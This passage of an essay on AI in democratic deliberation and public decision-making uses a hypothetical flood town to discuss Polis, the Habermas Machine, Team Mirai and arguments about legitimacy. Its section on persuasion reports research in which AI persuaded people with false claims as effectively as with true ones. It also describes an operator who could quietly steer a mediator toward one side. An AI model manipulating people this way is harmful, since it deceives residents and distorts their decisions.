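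Latour would reply that experts and officials already have the power to speak for things, and hold it more securely while scientists and politicians work separately. Bringing them together lets each question the other, with tests when they disagree. That is a reasonable answer for claims about how a thing behaves, but a poor one for claims about what people should do for it. If a hydrologist says the river will stay below three metres and it rises to four, everyone can see the mistake. But two hydrologists might agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the river should have its old flood plain back, and a later flood would not show which of them was right. New Zealand's law on the Whanganui River addresses who may speak for the river by having the government and the river's Māori tribes each nominate a guardian. The guardians still have to use their own judgement about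 what is good for it.

A shared forum might also put pressure on the scientists. The hydrologist may soften an unwelcome forecast if the councillors control her budget. Latour does not want political denunciation to spread to laboratories. His model case is the Lysenko affair, in which Soviet politicians backed a false theory of heredity. He wants science and politics to share their subjects but keep their own ways of working. That would be difficult with scientists and politicians in one room, and the town would at least need to protect the hydrologist's job.

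### Conflict and exclusion

Latour says that some people will still lose in a forum that gives everybody a spokesperson. He expects conflicts to multiply, because people will argue about soils and rivers that they used to leave to scientists. He also distinguishes a minority from the excluded. In the Amazon, a union of rubber tappers that loses a vote can look for allies and win the next one, but a union that nobody invited cannot even follow the negotiation.

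That distinction is useful, though less so for a group that loses an irreversible decision. If the downstream village has two of twenty seats and the town builds the wall, winning a majority five years later will not remove it. The village might do better with a right to compensation than with a seat.

Latour also expects denunciation to disappear from politics, because he thinks indignation makes little sense when a test may change what everyone believes about the parties. This seems too hopeful. If the contractor knew about the broken gauge and kept quiet, the eastern district's residents would have good reason to denounce him, and more measurements would not address their complaint.

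### Responsibility when things are actors

One night the town's gate closes too early and ruins a farmer's crop. Latour's approach would trace how the rain, the sensor, the model, the gate and the operator on duty each contributed to the accident. Verso Books' *Bruno Latour Occupy Earth* argues that speaking of myriad actors is much the same as speaking of none, and that Latour leaves out production. Here, that would mean leaving out who made the gate, who bought it and who saved money by not repairing the sensor.

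Without the long list, the town might simply blame the operator. An investigator has to know what the sensor recorded before she can ask who should have repaired it. But while a sensor can help explain the loss, it cannot compensate the farmer or resign.

The town could require a named person to answer for each device. Choosing the device's spokesperson could be a serious mistake, even though she knows the device best and seems the natural choice. The engineer who speaks for the model may be a junior employee who advised against buying it. If she also has to answer for its failures, the councillors who ignored her advice can blame her for their decision.

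## People decide, machines inform and mediate

The engineer who speaks for the flood model can advise the town without casting a vote on its behalf. Many researchers and software developers would limit automated systems to a similar role throughout politics. People would set the objective and make the final decision, while machines would supply information, collect views from far more people than a public meeting can hold, and help those people find points of agreement. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which several contributors take this view. De Liddo and colleagues, for example, want AI to help communities keep track of arguments and unresolved disagreements, while people do the judging.

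The case for using machines starts from what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. A democratic procedure should count people equally, include as many of them as possible and get them to think carefully, but it is hard to do all three at once. Elections count everyone equally but don't require much thought. Citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of people discuss an issue at length, involve careful thought but include very few people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Public consultation helped to produce a new formula that doctors and patient groups praised, but the process took 20 years.

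### Polis and vTaiwan

Polis, a free program released in 2012, tries to include many people without letting them shout at one another. A consultation works as follows:

1. An organiser poses a question, and participants answer it with short statements.
2. Other participants vote to agree or disagree with each statement, or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement.
3. The software groups people who vote alike.
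4. It then looks for statements that have support in every group.

The last step can give a very different result from a simple count. Suppose 1,000 flood town residents take part, in two groups of 800 and 200. "Build the wall" is supported by 90% of the large group and 5% of the small one, while "publish the flood maps" is supported by 70% of each. A simple count puts the wall first, by 73% to 70%. One way to reward support across groups is to multiply the two groups' rates, which puts the maps first, by 0.49 to 0.045.

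Taiwan is the best-known user of Polis. In 2014 students occupied its parliament over a trade deal with China, and volunteers from that movement helped set up vTaiwan, a consultation process that used Polis. In 2015 vTaiwan took up the dispute over Uber. Participants disagreed about the company but largely agreed on points such as insurance for passengers, and the government's 2016 rules for app-based taxis reflected some of this agreement. By vTaiwan's own count, 80% of the 26 national technology issues it discussed led to government action. That count includes actions other than legislation, and it does not show what the government would have done anyway.

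A later consultation began with text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, asking people what to do about false information online. According to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, it led to a 2024 law against online fraud that makes platforms verify their advertisers' identities. Tang thinks such consultations need an urgent problem and a leader who promises in advance to respond to the result.

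Agreement across groups is also easier to find on some matters than on others. In 2025 the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to collect ideas for a 25-year plan, and about a tenth of its residents took part. Of the 3,940 ideas, 2,370 had the agreement of more than 80% of respondents. That is encouraging in a divided country, but people can agree with all of these ideas without giving anything up, and the county still has to decide which ones to pay for.

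### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only rank what participants have written. A language model can write something new that more of them would accept. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works like a mediator who meets each side in private:

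1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
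6. The machine drafts revised statements in the same way, and the participants vote again.

The third step resembles voting by digital twin, but here the predicted votes only select drafts for people to judge. The election rule also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Otherwise, three versions of a statement for the basin might lose to a single one for the wall, even if most of the group preferred the basin.

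To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and offered them a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional.

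To assess the effect on opinions, the researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. In the main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, unanimous agreement rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change, so the mediated statement seems to have had an effect that reading the other side's views did not.

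The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. However, opinion moved toward the majority more often, with the initial majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

The researchers repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 UK residents, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert testimony, which a normal citizens' assembly would include. The machine could not check facts, so a false claim that everyone in a group believed could end up in the statement.

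The Habermas Machine's technology is now outdated. It used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The 2026 follow-up notes that one could build a version from ordinary chatbots, and mainly discusses how to make such a system fair and extend it to large groups. A newer model could read a thousand opinions at once, but the 2024 experiments tested groups of no more than five, so they can't show whether a thousand people would accept a single statement as theirs. *Habermolt* adds that faster mediators don't save participants time, because people still have to read, write and come back.

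People also have to be willing to take part. Sharoff's *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) predicts that AI will help marginalised groups join in, but also discusses a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it. A town that introduced an AI mediator to widen participation could hear mostly from people who like AI.

### Several statements, with a guarantee

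One statement may not be enough for a town with deep disagreements. Generative social choice, introduced by Fish and colleagues, produces a short list of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. A language model writes statements and predicts how people would rate them, and the method combines this with a mathematical guarantee like those theorists prove about voting rules.

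Suppose 1,000 residents write down their views on floods and the council wants five statements. Each statement should then represent 200 people. The model looks for a statement that 200 people would all rate highly and assigns it to the 200 who would like it most. It then repeats this with the remaining 800 until everyone has a statement.

The guarantee protects only groups large enough to deserve a statement. If 200 residents would all give at least 8 out of 10 to a statement about flooded basements, the process must give at least one of them a statement that they rate 8 or higher. The guarantee doesn't cover a group of 150 with an equally strong shared view.

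The proof assumes that the model predicts ratings correctly and finds the best statement for each group. A real model does this only approximately, and it may predict some people's views less accurately than others', as the models did in the Brazilian test of digital twins. The guarantee is still useful because its assumptions are exactly what engineers need to check. They can show residents the statements and compare their real ratings with the predicted ones.

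### Anno's broad listening

Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer, has applied similar ideas in elections. He ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 as an independent and came fifth of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes his method as "broad listening". An AI avatar answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream, and anyone could propose changes to his manifesto on a website that programmers use to edit code.

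Anno won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in July 2025, when his new party, Team Mirai, received more than 1.5 million votes. The Japan News' *Japan’s Team Mirai Secures 11 Seats in Its 1st Lower House Election* (2026) reports that the party fielded 14 candidates in February 2026 and won 11 seats, all through proportional representation. These results don't show that voters wanted broad listening. Anno suggested that the party, as the only one arguing against a consumption tax cut, had attracted people who opposed the cut.

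The party's software also interviews people. By December 2025 it had held more than 8,200 interviews, and nearly a third of the interview time was about a bill to shrink parliament. In one 40-minute session, the chatbot asked how the respondent would feel about cutting only the seats filled by proportional representation. The respondent did not want to discuss such details and insisted that a cut would show the public that parliament could reform itself. A questionnaire would probably have missed this. An AI-generated summary then condensed more than 36,000 messages into 13 findings and cited individual remarks so that readers could check the findings.

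### Who writes the question and picks the rule

Whoever runs a mediator decides a lot before anyone gives an opinion, including which questions people discuss. For the Habermas Machine, the researchers had a language model generate questions and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. That is sensible in an experiment, but a government that did the same could remove an issue people wanted to argue about.

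The way the system combines opinions matters too. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the goal, the training data and the method of combining views each contain an idea of what deliberation is for. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine tried several such methods, some of which would disagree about the flood town. Suppose five residents rate two draft statements out of 10:

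| Draft | Ratings | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall now | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Build the wall after compensating the eastern district | 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 | 5.8 | 5 |

A system that maximises average satisfaction picks the first draft, while one that protects the least satisfied person picks the second. Residents who see only the winning statement would not know that the designer's choice of method decided the outcome.

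Human chairs make such choices too, and a town could publish the method and let residents vote on it before anyone knows which draft it favours. Polis is partly open in this way, because its code is public and participants write the statements. The process becomes less open if a language model then summarises the results. *Agora* (2026) notes the concern that such models may misrepresent people and concentrate the power to interpret what they said.

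Other critics object to the search for agreement itself. Volpe points out that Habermas did not want to steer deliberation towards consensus, and thinks a machine built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason with one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports this argument. Tessler and colleagues answer in the 2024 paper that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. Tang similarly looks for proposals people can live with, which is less demanding than unanimous support.

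That answer works for many disputes about priorities, but it is less convincing when one side is factually right. If the eastern district's residents say that a broken gauge has hidden their losses, they need someone to check the gauge. A statement everyone can accept might instead call for "better data in future" and leave the old figures in place.

The participants in the 2024 experiments also never talked to one another. The researchers acknowledge that private mediation gives up the chance to form relationships, and Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen this human side of deliberation. An online system could still lead to a meeting, where residents who arrive with a list of points they already agree on may have more time to discuss the rest.

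### Being heard and having power

Anno decides which proposals enter Team Mirai's manifesto. Version 1.0 received about 9,700 suggestions, and the party accepted 348 of them, or 3.6%. A chatbot that turns conversations into formal proposals made it much easier to send suggestions to the party, but also made any one suggestion much less likely to change the manifesto. It produced 98% of the suggestions, and only about 2% of those were accepted. Most of the roughly 200 suggestions filed without it were accepted, perhaps because the people who filed them knew the manifesto better or were making technical corrections.

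Governments can also stop listening. According to Anno, Taiwan's Join, a consultation platform inside the government, has lost users since Tang left office and has also lost its engineering support. Critics such as Oleart and Palomo Hernández worry more generally that technical fixes make political conflicts look like problems of communication. If the flood town's council has already promised the contract to a wall builder, a better consultation makes the process more pleasant for residents but gives them no influence over the decision.

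Supporters of this position can accept much of this, because they want elected people to decide. Anno knows that the people who use his tools are not a representative sample, so he treats their suggestions as ideas rather than votes. One suggestion was public funding for a vaccine for pregnant women that protects their babies from a respiratory virus. He added it to his platform within a day, and the person who proposed it could see the change.

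Consultation can still give people some power if officials bind themselves beforehand. A council could promise to vote on any proposal that wins 60% support in every group, and to publish its reasons if it rejects one. The council would still make the decision, but ignoring residents would be more embarrassing. The promise would help only if residents also controlled what went into the consultation.

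### Do citizens learn to defer?

People who let software summarise every argument may become worse at arguing or stop trusting their own opinions. One result from the Habermas Machine experiments could support this worry. In two thirds of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. They may have learned from the other members of the group or been swayed by fluent prose.

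The evidence does not settle which. Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in only 30% of rounds, and reported no change in 60%. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the convergence was probably not specific to machines. All of this took place within about an hour. Learning to defer would take months or years of use, and a study of it would have to compare regular users of such a mediator with non-users.

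*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) points to something between independence and obedience. The respondent who refused to follow the Mirai chatbot into the details of electoral reform is one small example of someone not deferring blindly.

Designers can also try to reduce the need for a mediator. *Agora* describes a tool that lets people practise finding consensus themselves, with AI characters based on what real people have said. A town could use something like it before a public meeting. This would take residents more time than letting a machine draft the agreement, losing some of the efficiency that made mediators attractive.

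### When a mediator persuades

A mediator that explains the issues to people can also change their minds, deliberately or not. The best evidence on how strongly AI can persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

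| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points. In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

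AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

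When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new donation.

These systems were instructed to persuade, whereas the Habermas Machine's task was to write statements that a group would endorse. Its developers also tested whether slanted statements explained the shifts in opinion and found no evidence that they did. But an operator could tell a mediator to favour the wall, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that residents would have trouble noticing. The companies that supply the models could also favour one side by deciding which positions their systems will argue for.

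The same results suggest some protections. A town could limit the mediator to short messages and have someone independent check its claims. It could also wait a few weeks between the consultation and the vote, because any persuasive effect would be near its peak on the same evening. During that wait, however, people may also forget accurate information they learned.

### The flood town's consultation

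Suppose a town council asks residents how the town should protect itself from floods. Participants fall into two groups, one that wants a wall and one that wants a basin, and fewer than a fifth of each group support the other's project. A retired plumber suggests that whichever district loses should get removable barriers before winter, and 78% of one group and 74% of the other support her proposal. It might never have come up if the council had asked only whether to build the wall or the basin.

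A mediator then drafts a statement that recommends the basin, with removable barriers for the shops in the old centre. After a round of criticism, most people in both groups endorse it. But the basin uses up the entire budget of 10 million euros, and the barriers cost another 300,000. The town's treasurer notices this, as the mediator had no access to the budget.

The councillors could build the basin without the barriers, but many shopkeepers accepted the basin only because the barriers came with it. They could also ask residents to start again, or borrow the money. They vote seven to four to borrow it. The minutes record each councillor's vote, so if the barriers have not arrived by the first storm, the shopkeepers can look up who promised them.

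## The case that public decisions must be made by answerable people

In the flood town, the shopkeepers can look up who promised them barriers and ask that person for an explanation. Several philosophers and political theorists think a government owes people something like this even when its decisions are good. They argue that an automated system could choose the right project, pay the right households and still govern illegitimately. They disagree about why. Residents may be unable to understand the decision or take part in it, the decision may rest on the wrong kind of reason, or nobody may have given the system's operators the right to make it. Better engineering could solve only some of these problems.

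### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The simplest version of the argument comes from Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*:

1. Legitimate procedures for making decisions must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits people's participation and comprehension.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of the procedures.

Danaher models this argument on Estlund's objection to rule by experts. It does not depend on computers seizing power or deciding badly, and Danaher expects that they will often decide better than people.

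The first premise rests on a mixed view of legitimacy, in which both results and procedures count. Someone who cared only about results might approve of cruelty to a witness if it produced more accurate evidence, while someone who cared only about procedure might accept a respectful process that clearly led to a bad decision. But the mixed view also weakens the premise, because if good results can make up for a worse procedure, a very accurate system might be worth some loss of participation and comprehension. Danaher accepts such trade-offs later in the article, despite the "must" in the premise.

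Danaher separates two worries about algorithms in government. The "hiddenness concern" is that organisations collect and use people's data covertly and without their consent. Privacy law deals with this concern. In 2014, for example, the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store data about their customers for up to two years. The "opacity concern" is that people cannot follow how a system reaches its outputs. This concern would remain even if every resident of the flood town had agreed to hand over their data.

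A sensible choice can make a system opaque. In an Amazon warehouse, software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. This wastes less space than sorting by type, and the workers know its purpose, but they cannot find anything unless the software plots their route. Danaher fears that governments will adopt automated systems for equally good reasons and end up with procedures that nobody can navigate without those systems.

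Danaher argues that respecting citizens as moral equals requires letting them examine and challenge the factors a system uses. They do not need to understand every line of code, but they need to know more than the system's general purpose, for instance that tax software picks out likely evaders. In the flood town, it would not be enough to tell residents that the model estimates damage. If they knew that it bases a shop's value on its turnover and a flat's on its rent, they could dispute those choices. Danaher thinks even this much information will often be hard to obtain, because companies and governments keep systems secret, machine learning produces rules that programmers cannot always explain, and each new algorithm depends on many older ones.

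### Why Danaher doubts both resistance and accommodation

One response is to dismantle such systems. Danaher doubts that this is practical, since the technology is everywhere and people hardly notice it, but his main objection is that society would lose too many benefits. Software can find patterns of tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and electricity grids that rely on data can make better use of renewable energy. Automation might also improve procedures. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that it protects minorities by limiting the role of officials' intuitions. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into code, but he thinks careful designers might reduce the problem.

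The other response is to keep the algorithms and help people to keep up with them. Danaher considers four ways of doing so:

- *Human review.* A 1995 European directive, since replaced, gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. But a reviewer cannot check a process that no human understands. If experts can understand it, everyone else depends on the experts.
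- *Enhancing people's minds.* Danaher had earlier proposed drugs or implants that improve reasoning. Even people at the limits of human ability would struggle with billions of data points, though enhancement might help ordinary citizens to catch up with experts.
- *Watching the authorities.* This is the "sousveillance" that Hughes favours. Cameras and recordings give citizens evidence, but they do not explain how an algorithm used it.
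- *Partnership with software.* Each citizen could have an AI assistant that explains the government's systems. Most people would depend on somebody else to build it, and they might simply defer to it. Danaher notes that top chess players could be poor partners for a computer because they were too inclined to second-guess it.

Danaher also considers merging minds with machines, but finds the idea speculative and doubts that the individual citizen would survive it. He concludes that a legal right to review, combined with some form of enhancement, is the most promising answer, but he is pessimistic about getting the enhancement in time.

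Anyone can now ask an AI assistant such as a chatbot to explain a council's published flood model. Danaher would reply that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding, which a calculator does not give its user. But a chatbot can teach the steps as well as supply the answer. Whether it helps would then depend on what residents ask and whether its explanation of the model is accurate.

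### The publicity argument

Erman observes in *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy* that the main reason for automating public decisions is the promise of lower costs and greater consistency. Neither benefit guarantees that people can learn why a decision went against them. The political theorist Beckman (2023) argues in *Algorithmic decision-making in public authority* that features of machine learning are in tension with legitimate authority, whether legitimacy rests on the popular will or on public reason.

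The publicity argument develops this worry for officials and courts, who apply laws that others have made. It draws on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that people must be able to see that they are being treated as equals, because they disagree about justice and tend to misjudge one another's interests. A public decision then has to meet two requirements:

- *Reason-giving.* The decision must rest on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the particular case.
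- *Accessibility.* The people affected, and others with a stake in the decision, must be able to learn those reasons.

A police officer who measures a car going over the speed limit has a reason to fine its driver. An officer who fines someone for driving a sports car, because sports cars often speed, lacks that reason even if the driver happened to be speeding. Decisions based on machine learning can have the same flaw. A model that scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime compares the defendant with people whom the authorities caught reoffending, so the score provides little information about what this defendant has done or intends.

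Automated systems lack accessibility for several reasons. Nobody can read a neural network's reasoning from the numbers it stores, and researchers cannot fully explain why their methods work. Politicians and the public often misunderstand what the systems can do. The systems also fail unexpectedly, for instance by misidentifying a picture after a few pixels change. Companies may also keep secret what outsiders could otherwise understand.

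Human officials are opaque too. A police officer who recognises a suspect's face cannot explain how, and an official may give a respectable reason for a decision that came from dislike. The publicity argument can accept the first case. If nobody asked a person to explain how they matched a face to a driving licence, a machine may match them without an explanation too. The argument applies where a machine's score would replace the reasons officials used to give. The second case is harder for the argument, because an insincere reason also hides how the official decided. But it still gives the person affected something to contest, and a written reason from a language model might do the same, even if it did not describe how the model worked.

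Better technology would address only half of the argument. A perfectly explainable system might show that it refused a household's flood payment because 80 of 100 similar households had exaggerated their claims. That reason is accessible, but it is not about anything this household did. The objection is strongest in cases like this, where a system predicts someone's conduct from the conduct of others. It does not rule out a model that estimates the depth of the water from a photograph of the family's wall. Such a model also relies on patterns in other cases, as an experienced inspector does, but it uses them to establish a fact about this home.

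The publicity argument also allows open institutions to use opaque systems, provided that they give public reasons for adopting them and that the body hearing appeals does not use them. A machine could then make the first decision on every flood claim, as long as a refused household could get a reasoned answer from a person.

### What, how and who

Explanations might be due to the person affected or to everybody. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that they are due first to the whole political community. The argument spells out, as three questions, the standards for power that Lazar also applies to contact tracing:

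- *What* do they use it for? The ends must be good enough to justify it.
- *How* do they use it? They must stay within limits, apply known rules consistently and face consequences if they do not. Lazar calls this procedural legitimacy.
- *Who* are they? They must have a right to the power, which in the case of governing comes from democratic authorisation. Lazar calls this proper authority.

A benevolent dictator could have a good answer to the first question and none to the third. Lazar adds that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the second and third questions have good answers, and supports this with an example about litter. A town decides to appoint 100 special constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders someone to pick up a wrapper and claims to be a constable. Lazar thinks the town has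 failed to give the constables authority, because nobody can tell them from impostors.

The story shows that citizens must be able to check who holds authority, but not that they need to know the reasons for each order. To argue that they do, Lazar compares a community to a person who follows a horoscope in everything and, by luck, does well. Someone who made the same choices and understood why they were right would be more in charge of their own life. Likewise, a town that built the basin because an incomprehensible model recommended it would be less self-governing than one that built it for reasons it understood and endorsed. This seems right, though the loss of self-government might be small if the town had good grounds to trust the model.

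Because the duty is to the community, it can exist even when the person affected has no complaint. If a household rightly loses a flood payment, but by a method nobody authorised, its neighbours still have reason to object. A duty to the community is also easier to fulfil, because the council need not explain every decision at the time, provided it can do so on request. If publishing the details would help people cheat, the council can explain the system to elected representatives in private, as Lazar thinks an army should when it uses AI against an enemy.

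### What an explanation has to contain

Lazar thinks citizens need to know which rules a model applied, what data it used, whether it treated similar cases alike and whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result. They also need to know which people shaped the decision and who authorised them. Lazar does not think they need a technical account of how the model works.

Australia's "Robodebt" scandal shows how useful such an explanation can be. An automated system sent thousands of notices telling people to repay benefits, using a rule that averaged their income over time. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in half a year and properly claimed benefits in the other half would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. The government should not have applied this rule, and people could understand what was wrong with it without knowing anything about neural networks.

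This is also Lazar's answer to the objection that human minds are opaque. An inspector can show which rule she followed and what evidence she had without revealing her private motives. That is a good answer, but it helps the defenders of automation as much as its critics, because the operators of an automated system can in principle show the same things about their system.

Lazar also wants explanations to show that a system responded to relevant factors, and to reveal the value judgements in its design. This is harder without some understanding of the model itself, so progress in explaining models still matters for this part of the duty. A council can easily show that a contractor had permission to build a flood model. But if poorer people live on the lower ground, it may be unable to show that the model ranked the eastern district lower because of the height of the ground rather than the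 wealth of the residents.

Some people would choose accuracy over explanation, just as a patient might prefer a more effective treatment that doctors can't explain to one they understand. Lazar replies that medicine has three advantages that governments often lack: trials can show whether a treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because software predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what that defendant would have done if released. As with Sætra's decision box, decisions that can't be explained are easier to accept where people can soon check the results.

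### The Algorithmic City

Others besides governments govern through software. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) uses "city" to mean the network of social relations that algorithms mediate, through social media, search engines, online marketplaces, messaging and chatbots. This definition excludes software that only helps officials analyse something, such as a program that calculates risk scores for judges. It therefore covers an app that residents use to warn one another about rising water, but not the council's flood model.

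Lazar finds three kinds of power in such relations. The app's owner has power *over* residents, since it can hide their warnings or remove an option. The app also creates power *between* residents, because it lets one of them frighten the whole street with a false rumour. Finally, it works *through* their relations to change society, so that after ten years the street may have no way to organise an evacuation without the app.

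Lazar thinks this kind of power can be justified, but only if it passes the same three tests. In the 2022 paper, Lazar argues that users' agreement to a company's terms means little when refusing would cut them off from much of ordinary life, and that data from people who agree can reveal things about people who did not. If so, the demand for answerable people also applies to companies that nobody elected, at least when the stakes are high.

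### Who gave them the power?

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that research on automated decisions has neglected Lazar's "who" question. Researchers, they say, have spent years making systems fair and accurate without asking whether the systems' operators should have the power at all. They call this the question of legitimacy, so their "legitimacy" is roughly Lazar's "authority". Like Estlund, they deny that competence gives anyone a right to decide for others.

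Public acceptance does not make power legitimate, because the public can be mistaken. Enron and Volkswagen, for example, had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be especially likely with automated systems, because people are reluctant to question services they rely on every day and because software looks objective. They accept that good results can sometimes justify a use of power without making it legitimate. The apartheid government of South Africa had no right to rule, but it was still permissible for it to enforce the law against murder.

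The case for answerable decision-makers does not require a new vote for every new tool. A bank that is already allowed to decide on loans needs new authority only if automation changes its power or brings someone new into the decision. The company Northpointe gained power over court decisions because its design choices for COMPAS, its software for assessing defendants, began to affect whom American courts detained before trial.

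Stone and Mittelstadt then compare three possible sources of legitimacy: consent, Rawls's public reasons and democratic authorisation. Consent has to be informed and voluntary, but a defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. Poorer people usually have the fewest alternatives, so they would be the most likely to face systems they never freely accepted. Public reasons can settle general questions, such as whether citizens should have equal rights, but reasonable people will still disagree about how many harmless defendants a court may detain to prevent one crime. Democratic authorisation can work despite such disagreement because it gives everyone equal influence over who gets the power. Real democracies fall short of equal influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

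This argument does not depend on how well anyone understands the software. A defendant who received an excellent explanation of it could give better-informed consent, but would still have no other court to choose.

### Do governments not delegate all the time?

Sætra points out that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. If a parliament may leave the approval of medicines to a drug agency, it is not obvious why it could not also leave other decisions to software. Danaher replies that dependence on experts is a compromise that people should overcome if they can, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. But if the compromise is acceptable today, an opaque system that is no harder to challenge than a drug agency should be acceptable too.

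Stone and Mittelstadt use delegation as a model. A parliament licenses insurance companies, tells them how much capital to hold and forbids discrimination, but does not set individual premiums. Elected bodies could similarly set limits for automated systems and leave the technical choices to specialists. But technical choices can also be political. A specialist who decides how many false alarms a flood warning system may give is also deciding how often residents will leave their beds unnecessarily.

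Copyright law shows how delegation can go wrong. Governments usually protect online platforms from liability for pirated material if the platforms remove it promptly. Platforms save money by letting software remove too much, including material users were entitled to post. Lazar argues that the platforms are in effect rewriting the law without permission. He wants a trail of authorisation that leads from each decision back to the public. A contractor's subcontractor may lack such a trail, but a drug agency usually has one, because a statute defines its task and its head can be made to testify.

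Citron and another legal scholar, Ryan Calo, argue that legislatures give agencies power because of their expertise, and that agencies undermine this justification when they use systems their staff do not understand. Stone and Mittelstadt object that expertise never entitled anyone to power. Both points can be true. If a parliament gave the flood agency its powers so that hydrologists would judge the risks, the agency may be exceeding what the parliament agreed to when it passes those judgements to a supplier.

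The comparison with agencies therefore supports automation under an answerable authority much more than it supports a system with nobody above it. It also shows a limit of the case against machines. Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt, and the publicity argument all require people to authorise a system and answer for it, but not to make each decision. Danaher comes closer to saying a person must make each decision, because his first premise requires participation as well as comprehension.

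### A flood system that anyone could understand

Even if engineers gave the flood town software so clear that any resident could follow all of its reasoning in an evening, each argument would still give some reason to object. The town could also automate some of its work under each argument.

| Argument | Possible objection to the clear system | What it would allow in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Danaher | Residents understand the ranking of projects but have no part in it | A ranking whose factors residents can challenge and change |
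| Publicity | It refuses a family's claim because similar families cheated | Software that measures the damage in each home, with appeals to a person |
| Lazar | Its operators use it for something nobody authorised | Automatic gates and payments under known rules, with officials who can explain them |
| Stone and Mittelstadt | The supplier has taken over a choice that belonged to the council | Technical choices by the supplier, within limits set by elected councillors |

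A resident reading the system's explanation might discover that the supplier counted each of the eastern district's 400 basement flats as half a home. The ranking therefore credits the basin with protecting 1,000 homes instead of 1,200. The basin still ranks well above the wall, which protects 300, so the error doesn't change what the town builds. But the council never discussed whether a basement flat should count as a whole home, and the people who live in those flats could reasonably ask who decided to count each one as half.

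## Are machines better judges of political questions?

The supplier that counted a basement flat as half a home may have predicted the depth of the water in every street correctly. Its mistake, if it made one, was about how much those homes matter. The claim that machines are better judges of politics than people can therefore mean at least three things:

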